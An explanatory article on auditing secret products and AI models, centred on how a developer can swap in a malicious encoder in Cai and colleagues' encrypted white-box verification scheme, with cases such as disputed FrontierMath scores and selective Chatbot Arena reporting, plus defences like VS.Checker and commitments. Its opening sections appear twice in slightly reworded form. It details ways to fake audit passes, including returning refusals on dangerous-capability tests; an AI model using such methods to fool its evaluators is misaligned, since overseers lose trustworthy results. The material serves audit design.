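# Trusting an audited party's code: how a developer can substitute a malicious encoder, and what defences exist

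## Why would an auditor rely on code run by the company it audits?

An *auditor* tests whether a product made by someone else, the *developer*, does what a public *specification* requires. The developer usually keeps the product's internals secret. With software, and especially with AI models, the auditor often never receives a copy of the product. The developer runs it on its own machines, with its own supporting programs, and sends back the results. A dishonest developer can replace one of those programs with a version that gives the answers the auditor wants to see, so that a faulty product passes the audit.

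Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new AI model would help someone build a weapon. The developer will not hand over the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produced, and the auditor will not hand over its test questions. When *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) described this standoff, leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some of the test questions are dangerous in themselves, and a developer that has seen them might train on them, by accident or on purpose, after which the score means little. Such accidents are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026),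 a test for AI agents that operate screens, runs its private questions on a company's service only if the company guarantees not to keep or freely reuse them.

The auditor usually accepts the developer's terms, because the developer can decline to take part. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received a leading model's weights in readable form so that it could protect its questions. The developer therefore runs the test on its own machines, and the auditor gets a score.

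In December 2024 OpenAI announced such a score, saying its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which most rivals managed about 2%. The research institute Epoch AI had written the problems, but OpenAI had paid for them and could see most of the solutions, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI thought the score legitimate, but Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes him as adding that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete." When Epoch AI ran its own test of the released o3 the following April, the model scored nearer 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* recounts. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, but Epoch AI could only list possible reasons for the gap: more computing time, better software around the model,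 or a different selection of the problems.

### Black-box and white-box testing

In *black-box* testing, the auditor sends inputs to the model and sees only the outputs. In *white-box* testing, it also sees the model's weights and the intermediate values the model computes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that white-box access lets an auditor attack the model more effectively, explain its behaviour better, and retrain it to see what results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that stronger access also brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Full disclosure would settle most of an auditor's doubts, but it would also give away the company's main asset.

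Most outside evaluators of leading AI models had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor who queries a system over a network cannot see whether the system answering is the one being audited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore overstates when it calls the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice, because that holds only if the two systems are the same. Car inspectors have the car itself, so Volkswagen had to write software that recognised an emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure. An AI developer doesn't need such software, Bucknall and colleagues point out, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system throughout.

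A middle way between the two extremes leads to the problem of replaceable code. Cai, Karakostas and Wassyng (2018), in *Secure and trusted white-box verification*, start with a carmaker that buys an engine component from a subcontractor. The carmaker has to check the component, a government agency has to check the car, and neither company wants to reveal settings that took years of experiment to find. But a company might reveal how the parts connect, which a good mechanic would work out anyway. Cai and colleagues argue that cryptography lets an auditor use that information without learning anything more.

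### Four tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. In practice, nobody can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor that has recorded the hash of an agreed program can therefore detect even a one-character change in any copy it receives.

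A *commitment* hides a value that its maker can reveal later but cannot change. Suppose the auditor has fixed a pass mark of 80 and does not want to reveal it before the test, while the developer fears that the auditor will change it afterwards. The auditor joins "80" to a long random number and publishes the hash of the two together. The random number stops the developer from finding the mark by hashing every number from 0 to 100. After the test, the auditor reveals both numbers and the developer recomputes the hash to check that the mark has not changed. The formal definition that Cai and colleagues use sets two requirements. A receiver who is shown a commitment to one of two values cannot guess which with probability better than $1/2 + 1/p(K)$, and a maker who tries to open a different value is caught with probability at least $1 - 1/p(K)$. $K$ sets the strength of the scheme, and both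 bounds must hold for every polynomial $p$ once $K$ is large enough.

*Ordinary encryption* scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. For example, shifting each letter three places forward turns CAT into FDW, and the key is the number three. Real ciphers are much stronger, but they also use a key to control who can read the message. An ordinary program cannot do anything useful with FDW, so if the auditor encrypts its questions, someone has to decrypt them before the model can answer.

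*Homomorphic encryption* removes that obstacle. Take a toy cipher that multiplies every number by a secret 7. The owner encrypts 2 and 3 as 14 and 21 and gives those to a stranger, who adds them and returns 35. The owner divides by 7 and reads 5. The stranger has done the sum without seeing either number. This toy is trivial to break and copes only with addition, whereas a *fully* homomorphic scheme handles any computation that one can write as a circuit $C$:

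$$\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Eval}(C, \mathrm{Enc}(x))) = C(x)$$

That is, encrypting $x$, running $C$ on the encrypted version and decrypting gives the same answer as running $C$ on $x$ directly.

Cai and colleagues let the auditor run a design it cannot read. The developer encrypts the contents of each component, and the auditor runs the encrypted design on test inputs. The results come out encrypted, and the key that decrypts them would also decrypt the design. So the developer has to keep the key and run the *encoder*, the program that encrypts the auditor's test inputs and decrypts the results. The auditor relies on the developer's code because doing this work itself would require the key.

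### Where the developer can interfere

The encoder is one weak point among several. Suppose the specification for a boiler's control software requires an alarm whenever the pressure exceeds 50, but the product stays silent between 50 and 60. The auditor picks 55 as a test input, which should expose the fault. If the developer controls every step of the audit, it has at least five ways to hide the fault.

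1. **The product submitted.** The developer submits a repaired copy and goes on selling the faulty one. The finding is true, but of something else. Honest versions of this gap are routine: the Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model that the public could use was, in Google's word, a "variation" of the one that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes.
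2. **The encoding of inputs.** The auditor asks for 55 and the encoder encrypts 70. The product sounds its alarm, correctly, and the auditor records a pass at a pressure the product never received.
3. **The run.** The developer ignores the product and computes the right answer from the public specification. Trask and colleagues use the word *veracity* for what is missing here: whoever operates a machine can pretend to run the requested program, run another, and send back false results.
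4. **The decoding of results.** The product stays silent, and the decoding program prints "alarm".
5. **The report.** Every run is genuine, but the developer chooses which ones anybody hears about. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that one leading AI company tried 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best.

In Cai and colleagues' arrangement, the auditor does the main computation itself. This removes the third of these openings and leaves the encoder as the obvious target. All five openings exist when an AI company tests its own model and announces a score.

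### Bug or sabotage

Test software is full of ordinary mistakes, so a wrong result is not necessarily dishonest. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how researchers had to revise a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 within days of reporting it. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce scientific work. An outside researcher had found that running the model with different software raised its score drastically, especially once a few grading errors were corrected. Anthropic describes a case in which the same model "failed" a customer-service task, as written, by finding a solution that was better for the customer.

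Accidental errors, like sabotage, probably tend to favour the developer, because developers hunt for errors that lower their score and have little reason to hunt for ones that raise it. This makes it hard to recognise sabotage just from whom an error helps.

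## Why would an auditor rely on code run by the company it audits?

In an audit, an *auditor* tests whether a product made by someone else, the *developer*, meets its *specification*, a public statement of what the product must do. The developer usually keeps the product's internals secret. With software, and especially with AI models, the auditor often never receives the product. The developer runs it on its own machines, alongside its own programs, and sends back the results. A dishonest developer can get a faulty product through the audit by replacing one of those programs with a version that gives the answers the auditor wants to see.

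Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new AI model would help someone build a weapon. Neither side will hand over what the other would need to run the test, a standoff described in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025). The developer will not share the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produced, because anyone who copies them has the model, and leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train when that paper was written. The auditor will not share its test questions because some are dangerous in themselves, and a developer that has seen them might train on them, by accident or on purpose, after which the score means little. Such accidents are common. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined, according to *Double Blind Evals*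 (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate screens, advises against running its private questions on any company's service without a guarantee that the company will not keep them or will restrict their use.

Such tests are mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has ever given an outside evaluator a leading model's weights in readable form so that the evaluator could keep its questions private. Instead, the developer keeps the model and runs the test on its own machines, and the auditor gets a score.

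In December 2024 OpenAI announced a score of this kind, saying that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which most rivals managed about 2%. The research institute Epoch AI had written the problems, but its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had paid for them and could see most of the solutions. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* reproduces a statement by Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who thought OpenAI's score legitimate but added that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete". Epoch AI published its own result for o3 the following April, and according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* it was closer to 10%. OpenAI might have given the model more computing time, used better software around it, or tested it on a different selection of the problems.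 None of these would be cheating, but Epoch AI could only list them as possible explanations.

### Black-box and white-box testing

In *black-box* testing, the auditor sends inputs and sees only the outputs. In *white-box* testing, it also sees the model's weights and the intermediate values the model computes. White-box access allows stronger attacks on the model and better explanations of its behaviour, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and it lets the auditor retrain the model and examine the result. But the more access an auditor has, the closer it is to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Full disclosure would settle most of the auditor's doubts, but it would also give away the company's main asset.

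Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators of leading AI models had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Black-box results reflect a system's behaviour only if that system is the one answering the auditor's questions, which an auditor working over a network connection cannot see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore goes too far in calling such results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. Car inspectors have the car itself, so Volkswagen had to write software that recognised an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer does not need such a sophisticated method, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and never gives up control of the system.

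A compromise between these two extremes leads to the problem of replaceable code. In *Secure and trusted white-box verification*, Cai, Karakostas and Wassyng (2018) consider a carmaker that buys an engine component from a subcontractor. The carmaker has to check the component, and a government agency has to check the car, but neither company wants to reveal settings that took years of experiment to find. They may be willing to reveal how the parts connect, since a good mechanic could work that out anyway. Cai and colleagues show that, using cryptography, an auditor can do its check with this information and learn nothing more.

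### Four tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. With the widely used function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same hash. An auditor who has recorded the hash of an agreed program can therefore detect even a one-character change in any copy they receive.

A *commitment* hides a value that its maker can reveal later but cannot change. Suppose the auditor has set a pass mark of 80 and wants to keep it secret until after the test, but the developer fears that the auditor will change it afterwards. The auditor joins "80" to a long random number and publishes the hash of the result. Without the random number, the developer could hash every mark from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. After the test, the auditor reveals both numbers, and the developer recomputes the hash to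 check that it matches the published one.

The formal definition that Cai and colleagues use covers both fears. A receiver who holds a commitment to one of two values can guess which one with probability at most $1/2 + 1/p(K)$, and a maker who tries to open a different value is caught with probability at least $1 - 1/p(K)$. The number $K$ sets the strength of the scheme. For every polynomial $p$, both bounds must hold once $K$ is large enough.

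*Ordinary encryption* scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. For example, if each letter is shifted three places, CAT becomes FDW, and the key is the number three. Real ciphers are much stronger but use a key in the same way. An ordinary program cannot do anything useful with encrypted text like FDW, so if the auditor encrypts its questions, someone has to decrypt them before the model can answer.

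*Homomorphic encryption* gets round this. Take a toy cipher that multiplies every number by a secret 7. The owner encrypts 2 and 3 as 14 and 21 and gives those to a stranger, who adds them and returns 35. The owner divides by 7 and reads 5. The stranger has done the sum without seeing either number. Anyone could break this toy, and it copes only with addition, whereas a *fully* homomorphic scheme handles any computation that one can write as a circuit $C$:

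$$\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Eval}(C, \mathrm{Enc}(x))) = C(x)$$

Encrypting $x$, running $C$ on the encrypted version and decrypting gives the same answer as running $C$ on $x$ directly.

Cai and colleagues' method lets the auditor run a design without being able to read it. The key that decrypts the results would also decrypt the design, so the developer keeps the key and runs the *encoder*, the program that encrypts the auditor's test inputs and decrypts the results. The auditor could do without the developer's code only if it had the key, which would also let it read the design.

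### Where the developer can interfere

Steps other than the encoder are also vulnerable. For example, the specification for a boiler's control software might require an alarm whenever the pressure exceeds 50, but the product has a fault and stays silent between 50 and 60. The auditor picks 55 as a test input, which should expose the fault. A developer that controls every step has at least five ways to hide it.

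1. It can submit a repaired copy and go on selling the faulty one. The finding is true, but of a different product. Innocent versions of this gap are routine. The Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model that the public could use was, in Google's word, a "variation" of the one that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes.
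2. It can tamper with the encoding of inputs. The auditor asks for 55 and the encoder encrypts 70. The product sounds its alarm, correctly, and the auditor records a pass at a pressure the product never received.
3. It can fake the run, ignoring the product and computing the right answer from the public specification. Trask and colleagues use the word *veracity* for what is missing here: whoever operates a machine can pretend to run the requested program, run another, and send back false results.
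4. It can tamper with the decoding. The product stays silent and the encoder prints "alarm".
5. It can leave every run genuine and choose which ones to report. Singh and colleagues, whom Trask and colleagues cite, found that one leading AI company had tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the best.

When an AI company tests its own model and announces a score, it controls all five steps. In Cai and colleagues' arrangement, the auditor does the main computation itself, so the developer cannot fake it, and the encoder becomes the obvious target for tampering.

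### Bug or sabotage

Test software is full of ordinary mistakes, so a wrong result need not be a dishonest one. One research team revised its result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce scientific work, about a week after releasing it. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, running the model with different software raised its score drastically, especially once the team had fixed a few grading errors. Anthropic also describes the same model "failing" another task as written by finding a solution that served the user better.

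An auditor can't reliably identify sabotage by checking whether an error favours the developer, because honest mistakes will tend to favour the developer too. Developers look for errors that lower their score and have much less reason to look for ones that raise it.

Even an auditor who reads the code may miss a malicious function. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to hide one in innocent-looking code. In the 2015 round, which was about nuclear disarmament, entrants wrote a program to compare a warhead's radiation with a reference pattern and answer only yes or no, so that inspectors would learn nothing about the weapon's design. The entrants had to hide a way for a fake warhead to pass. The organiser, Craver (2016), writes in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* that they earned extra points if the flaw, once found, was "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error".

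Linus Åkesson won the Underhanded C Contest with about 60 lines of code. Two of the files give the same name to different number formats, so one part of the program passes 8-byte numbers to another part that reads them as 4-byte numbers. The program therefore compares only the first half of the measurement, and it shrinks large differences, so that readings of 10 and 1,000 look much alike. A cheating state could leave a little plutonium in a fake warhead and add another source that radiates in the half the program ignores. The contest didn't measure how often reviewers would miss such a flaw, because the judges knew that every entry had one. But programmers often make this kind of mistake by accident, so even someone with the full source code may find the fault and still not know whether it was deliberate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the contest, conceded in *“Underhanded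 C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there was no consensus on how to develop trusted software for such inspections.

An auditor of a secret AI model has less to go on than that. Epoch AI's scores for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also differed from OpenAI's, and Epoch wrote in a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, "We lack full insight into their methods." Financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud, and Brundage and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. They judge that lighter audits can catch some errors but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, and that audits meant to rule out deception were not yet feasible in January 2026.

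### Three questions for every defence

Since intent is so hard to establish, it makes more sense to ask for evidence of which program ran, whether it was the right one, and what it ran on. A hash identifies a file, but a developer can send the auditor the hash of the agreed program and run another, so the auditor also needs evidence that the hashed program is the one that ran. Even then, the agreed program may be the wrong one. Åkesson's code could run exactly as agreed, with a matching hash, and still pass a fake warhead. And a flawless test program proves little about a product if the developer runs it on a special version or uses easier questions.

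*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) builds similar requirements into a system that uses trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated parts of a processor that shield a program from the machine's owner. The system ties each result to the hashes of the model, test code and test data. It also catches honest mistakes, such as mixing up two audit results or deploying the wrong version of a model, without anyone having to judge whether they were deliberate.

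The auditor may cheat as well. It can misreport, failing a good product or passing a bad one. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. The auditor can also steal information. In a simpler version of Cai and colleagues' scheme, where the auditor encrypts its own test inputs, it could pass off an encrypted value from inside the design as a test input, ask the developer to process it, and learn something about what the developer had hidden. The encoder therefore handles the inputs as well as the results. To guard against misreporting, Cai and colleagues make the whole exchange public, so that anyone can repeat the check later. AI developers may want to watch an evaluator at work to be sure it stays within the agreed limits, but a developer that watches closely enough will see the test questions.

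## How can a substituted encoder make a faulty product pass?

Cai and colleagues first built their scheme on the assumption that the developer runs the agreed encoder, then asked what happens if it runs something else. This section also starts with the honest version, because a cheating developer can follow it in every respect but one and still get a faulty product approved.

### The product as a graph of tables

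Cai and colleagues use tables to describe a program, a notation that David Parnas introduced in the 1970s and that engineers have since used for critical software. Each row of a table has a condition and a formula. A thermostat's table might have one row that outputs "on" below 18 degrees and another that outputs "off" at 18 degrees or above. Exactly one row must apply to each possible input. One table's output can be another table's input, so the whole program forms a graph, with tables as its points and arrows showing where each result goes. The arrows can't form a loop, so a programmer has to write out repeated steps one after another.

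The developer publishes the shape of the graph but keeps secret the tables' contents and the values passed between them. Cai and colleagues admit that even the shape can reveal something. If a design includes an off-the-shelf part with a known structure, someone could find that structure in the graph.

Knowing the shape lets the auditor test more thoroughly than it could with a black box. It can track which rows its tests have reached and look for inputs that reach the others. It can also name a path through the graph and ask the developer for an input that follows it. *Secure and Trusted Verification* (Cai, 2015), the master's thesis behind the scheme, does not specify how the developer picks that input. A developer that knows where its product fails could therefore pick an input that misses the fault, without giving a false answer.

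Before encrypting anything, the developer splits the tables so that each row becomes a small table of its own. A row with condition $p$ and formula $f$ turns into

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} (\top, f(x)) & \text{if } p(x) \text{ holds} \\ (\bot, \bot) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\top$ marks a meaningful result, and $\bot$ marks an empty one that later tables should ignore.

### Encrypt, encode, evaluate

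Homomorphic encryption hides data, but a table is a small program. The first of the scheme's algorithms, VS.Encrypt, therefore turns each table into data. It writes the table as a circuit $C$ and describes that circuit in a string $S_C$. A *universal circuit* $U$ can imitate any circuit up to a given size if it receives the description as an input, so that $U(S_C, x) = C(x)$. The developer encrypts $S_C$ and gives it to the auditor together with $U$. With an encrypted test input, the auditor can then run the table without reading it:

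$$\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Eval}(U, \mathrm{Enc}(S_C), \mathrm{Enc}(x))) = U(S_C, x) = C(x)$$

The auditor does the Eval step, and the developer, which keeps the key, does the Dec step.

The encoder, VS.Encode, encrypts every test input. If a table's encrypted result leaves the program, the encoder decrypts it and returns the value. If the result goes to another table, the encoder returns only $\top$ or $\bot$. The auditor needs this symbol to know which tables to run next, but the value itself might reveal what the table does. For example, Cai points out that if a table gave the same number every time, the auditor could guess that it contains a constant.

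The auditor has the public key, so it could encrypt 46 itself, but the encoder records the inputs it has encrypted and won't process a result based on any other. This rule stops the auditor from passing off a value from inside the design as a test input. The encoder also reruns each table before decrypting, to check that the auditor's result is genuine. These checks guard only against cheating by the auditor.

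The public record contains the exchange between the two sides, the encrypted design, the program that generated the tests and the random seed it used. The third algorithm, VS.Eval, replays the audit from this record.

Nobody would need an encoder if the developer could give the auditor a program that the auditor could run freely but not understand. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. Goldwasser and colleagues later came close, but Cai explains that their technique still requires the developer to encode each input. Their technique would also hide both the graph and the tables, so the auditor could again do only black-box testing.

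### One test by hand

Cai and colleagues give an example program with eight single-row tables. It takes a number $a$ and a true-or-false value $b$. If table 1, 2 or 3 applies, its result, $z$, goes on to tables 5 and 6. Table 4's result goes straight to the output, and tables 7 and 8 use only $b$.

| Table | Condition | Formula | Result for $a = 46$, $b$ = True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a > 45$ | $a - 20$ | 26 |
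| 2 | $35 \le a \le 45$ | $a - 5$ | $\bot$ |
| 3 | $25 \le a < 35$ | $a$ | $\bot$ |
| 4 | $a < 25$ | 20 | $\bot$ |
| 5 | $z > 30$ | True | $\bot$ |
| 6 | $z \le 30$ | False | False |
| 7 | $b$ = True | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | $b$ = False | 3 | $\bot$ |

The auditor first asks the encoder to encrypt 46 once for each of tables 1 to 4 and True once for each of tables 7 and 8, and the encoder returns six encrypted copies. The auditor runs table 1 on the 46 encrypted for it and gets an encrypted $(\top, 26)$, which it can't read. It sends this to the encoder, which returns $\top$. The auditor now knows that table 1's condition holds for 46, but not that the result is 26. The encoder returns $\bot$ for tables 2, 3 and 4.

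Next, the auditor runs tables 5 and 6 on the encrypted 26. Since 26 is not greater than 30, table 5 gives an empty result and table 6 gives False. False is an output of the program, so the encoder decrypts it for the auditor to read. Tables 7 and 8 work the same way, with table 7 giving 2 and table 8 giving an empty result. The program therefore outputs False and 2.

Cai and colleagues get True where the table above has False because they compare 30 with 46, the input to table 1, instead of 26, its output. They also introduce the input as 26 before using 46 in every request. An input of 26 would still give False at table 6, because table 3 would pass it on unchanged. They later corrected the comparison.

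A reader can find this slip because the example shows the contents of all eight tables, but the auditor sees none of them. If an honest bug had made the encoder return True, the auditor would have recorded True and continued.

### Swapping the encoder

Suppose the specification requires True for every $a$ above 35. The product complies up to 45, because table 2 subtracts 5 and leaves more than 30. It also complies above 50, but when $a$ is above 45 and at most 50, table 1 subtracts 20 and leaves 30 or less, so the product outputs False. One wrong number could cause this fault, since the product would comply everywhere above 35 if table 1 subtracted 15 instead of 20. The test input 46 is in the failing range, so an honest audit would reject the product.

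The developer replaces VS.Encode with a malicious encoder, which Cai and colleagues call VS.Encode′. It works exactly like the original until it has to decrypt a final result. Then it works out what output the specification requires for the current test input and returns that instead. Cai and colleagues note that this is easy, because the specification is public and the developer knows the test input, which the auditor had to send over for encryption.

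The audit proceeds as before until the auditor asks about table 6. The auditor has run the table correctly and the encrypted result is False, but VS.Encode′ returns True. The auditor then compares True and 2 with the specification. If the specification also requires 2, both values match and the auditor accepts the product. The auditor made fourteen different requests, six for encrypted inputs and eight about results, and the developer answered thirteen of them honestly.

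The developer could instead tamper with the input by encrypting 51 for table 1. That table would then give 31, table 5 would give True, and the developer could decrypt every result honestly. The developer could also answer $\bot$ for an intermediate result that is actually meaningful, so that the auditor skips the tables that depend on it. On its own this would probably leave an output missing, but it would also mislead the auditor about which parts of the product the tests had reached.

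Agreeing on the most important tests in advance would not help. The scheme allows a public list of *critical points*, which are inputs paired with the outputs the product must give, but a malicious encoder can copy those outputs from the list.

### Why replaying the audit doesn't help

Cai and colleagues designed this version of VS.Eval to catch a dishonest or careless auditor. It recomputes each encrypted result in the public record. It then repeats the tests as an honest auditor would, using the same random seed, and checks that no test is missing from the record. It also compares the resulting verdict with the original auditor's. These checks would expose an auditor that skipped a test or failed a good product.

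For table 6, the record contains an encrypted result and the answer "True". VS.Eval recomputes the encrypted result and gets the same string, because the auditor made no mistake. VS.Eval has no key, so it can't check whether the string decrypts to "True". It takes the answer from the record, as the auditor did, and reaches the same verdict. Anyone who replays the audit correctly will therefore confirm that the product passed.

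A better replay program would not solve this. Cai and colleagues require an encryption scheme in which no efficient program $A$ can distinguish an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1:

$$\left|\Pr[A(\mathrm{Enc}(0)) = 1] - \Pr[A(\mathrm{Enc}(1)) = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(K)$$

Here $K$ is again the number that sets the strength of the scheme, and $\mathrm{negl}(K)$ eventually shrinks faster than $1/K^c$ for every positive $c$. A program that could tell from table 6's encrypted result that "True" was wrong would be distinguishing an encrypted True from an encrypted False, which this condition rules out. A careless developer might still contradict itself, for instance by giving different answers to the same request, but a developer that follows the specification consistently doesn't need to.

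### Honest and malicious developers

Cai and colleagues first call a developer honest if it uses VS.Encode to answer the auditor's requests. After adding VS.Checker, a program that lets the auditor question the developer, they call a developer honest only if it always runs both programs, and malicious otherwise. Cai's earlier thesis calls a developer malicious only if its replacement programs give different answers from the originals. That definition seems better, because a developer that rewrites the encoder to make it faster has not cheated anyone, and the auditor sees only the answers.

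It can be reasonable to assume the developer is honest. Cai and colleagues note that a company testing its own design to find faults gains nothing by deceiving itself. The assumption is much weaker when the developer needs a pass to sell the product. *Secure and Trusted Partial White-box Verification Based on Garbled Circuits* (Zhong, 2016) rebuilds the scheme with different cryptography and assumes that the two sides probably distrust each other.

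Cai also assumes that even a malicious developer uses VS.Encrypt to encrypt its design. Cai argues that cheating at this step gains the developer little, because it can't change the encrypted design once the auditor has it. The developer could encrypt a repaired version and sell the faulty one, but it could do that after any audit. This is a fair defence of the encryption step, but it also means that a flawless audit shows only that the encrypted design passed its tests.

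The scheme is supposed to give the auditor correctness and the developer secrecy, and the substitution breaks correctness. Cai and colleagues require the auditor's verdict on the encrypted design to match two others, except with negligible probability. The first is the verdict the auditor would have reached with the design in plain view, and the second is the verdict an honest auditor would reach on the same encrypted design. In the example, an auditor who could read the tables would see False at 46 and reject the product, but the auditor who relies on VS.Encode′ accepts it, so the first requirement fails. The second still holds, which is why the replay finds nothing wrong. Their proof of correctness is sound for an honest developer, but it relies on the auditor getting the final outputs by asking the developer to run VS.Encode.

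The developer's design stays secret even when the developer substitutes a malicious encoder. Cai and colleagues define secrecy by comparing the real encrypted design with an encrypted dummy that has the same graph but different tables. Even a malicious auditor must be unable to tell which design it has if it gets the same answers to its requests in both cases. This protects the developer against the auditor, and a developer that gives false answers does not weaken its own protection, so the substitution harms only the auditor.

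### The same problem without encryption

The attack can work against any audit in which the auditor learns about the product only through a program that the developer runs, whether or not the audit uses tables or homomorphic encryption. If the developer of a faulty product can work out what a sound one would have answered, it can send those answers instead. The auditor then sees exactly what it would have seen from an honest developer with a sound product. Any useful audit has to pass that sound product, so it has to pass the faulty one too. More tests make no difference as long as the developer can work out the right answer to each.

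How easily a substituted encoder can fake a pass depends on how easily the developer can produce passing answers. In Cai and colleagues' setting, the developer can get every answer from the public specification. Faking a high score on a mathematics test with private solutions is harder, because the developer has to find the correct answers some other way. Faking a safe result on a dangerous-capability test is much easier, because the answer that counts as safe is usually a refusal or a failure. A developer whose model would explain how to build a weapon can send back a refusal without knowing anything about weapons.

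This problem may persist in AI audits for some time. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous, "deception-resilient" verification, and recommend the lowest as the baseline for frontier AI in general. An audit at that level probably still depends partly on the developer's honesty.

To do better, the auditor needs either another source of evidence about the product or a way to make false answers hard to construct. Cai and colleagues rejected using a server controlled jointly by both sides as that source, partly because an attacker might take it over. Instead, they have the auditor question the developer through VS.Checker, even though the developer also runs that program and could replace it too.

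## Can the auditor catch the substitution by questioning the developer?

A malicious encoder can go undetected because the developer can work out every answer an honest encoder would give for a sound product. Cai and colleagues propose VS.Checker, which requires an answer the developer shouldn't be able to work out. The auditor picks a secret key and has the developer return the product's result scrambled under that key. A developer who lied about the result would have to scramble the false result in the same way without having the key. Cai and colleagues argue that the auditor could detect even a replacement for VS.Checker from its answers.

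### A second layer of encryption

Suppose the auditor has run table 6 and holds its encrypted result, $\mathrm{Enc}(c)$. The encoder has told the auditor that the result is $c'$, and the auditor wants to know whether $c'$ equals $c$. It can't decrypt the result, but it can compute on it, and encryption is itself a computation. So the auditor takes an ordinary cipher $E$ with a secret key $k$ and runs it on the encrypted result:

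$$y = \mathrm{Eval}(E, \mathrm{Enc}(k), \mathrm{Enc}(c)), \qquad \mathrm{Dec}(y) = E_k(c)$$

The result now has two layers of encryption, with the auditor's inside the developer's. The developer removes the outer layer and returns $d = E_k(c)$. The auditor removes the inner layer and compares $c$ with $c'$.

For example, the auditor's cipher might add a secret string to the message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. If the true result is 0101 and the secret string is 0011, the developer removes the outer layer, finds 0110 and returns it. The auditor adds 0011 again and gets 0101. If the encoder had given the result as 1101, the auditor would know that one of the developer's two answers was false.

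The auditor can check every kind of answer the encoder gives. If it asked for an encryption of 46, it can confirm that it didn't get an encryption of 51. It can check a final output, like table 6's, as described above. With an intermediate result, it applies its cipher only to the symbol that marks the result as meaningful ($\top$) or empty ($\bot$). If it also applied the cipher to the value, it would learn the hidden 26 that table 1 passes on. Cai explains that this is why every table's result carries a separate symbol. The auditor starts with the inputs and works through the graph in order, because a correct decryption at table 6 means little if the developer encrypted the wrong input for table 1.

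### Why the developer seals its answer

Without further protection, VS.Checker would let a dishonest auditor decrypt anything it liked. The auditor could apply its cipher to the encrypted 26, or to the encrypted bits that describe a table, and the developer would not recognise what it was handing over. The developer can inspect the request only if it has $k$, but then it can also forge its answer. Cai and colleagues solve this problem with a commitment, which they compare to a sealed envelope.

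1. The auditor sends $y$ and names the encrypted value in the public record that it used to make $y$.
2. The developer decrypts $y$ to get $d$, seals $d$ and gives the auditor the envelope.
3. The auditor reveals $k$. The developer can no longer change $d$.
4. The developer recomputes $y$ from the key and the recorded value. If it gets the same $y$, it opens the envelope, and otherwise it refuses.
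5. The auditor decrypts $d$ and compares it with the encoder's answer.

Eval always gives the same output for the same inputs, so anyone with the record can repeat step 4. If the developer refuses a legitimate request, everyone can see that the refusal was unjustified.

The envelope is a commitment scheme that Moni Naor published in 1991. The auditor first picks $q$ of $2q$ positions at random. The developer picks a secret seed of $K$ bits, stretches it into $2q$ bits that look random, and shows the auditor the bits in the chosen positions. It then encodes its answer, using a code in which the encodings of any two answers differ in at least $\varepsilon q$ places, and masks the result with the other $q$ bits. To open the envelope, it reveals the seed.

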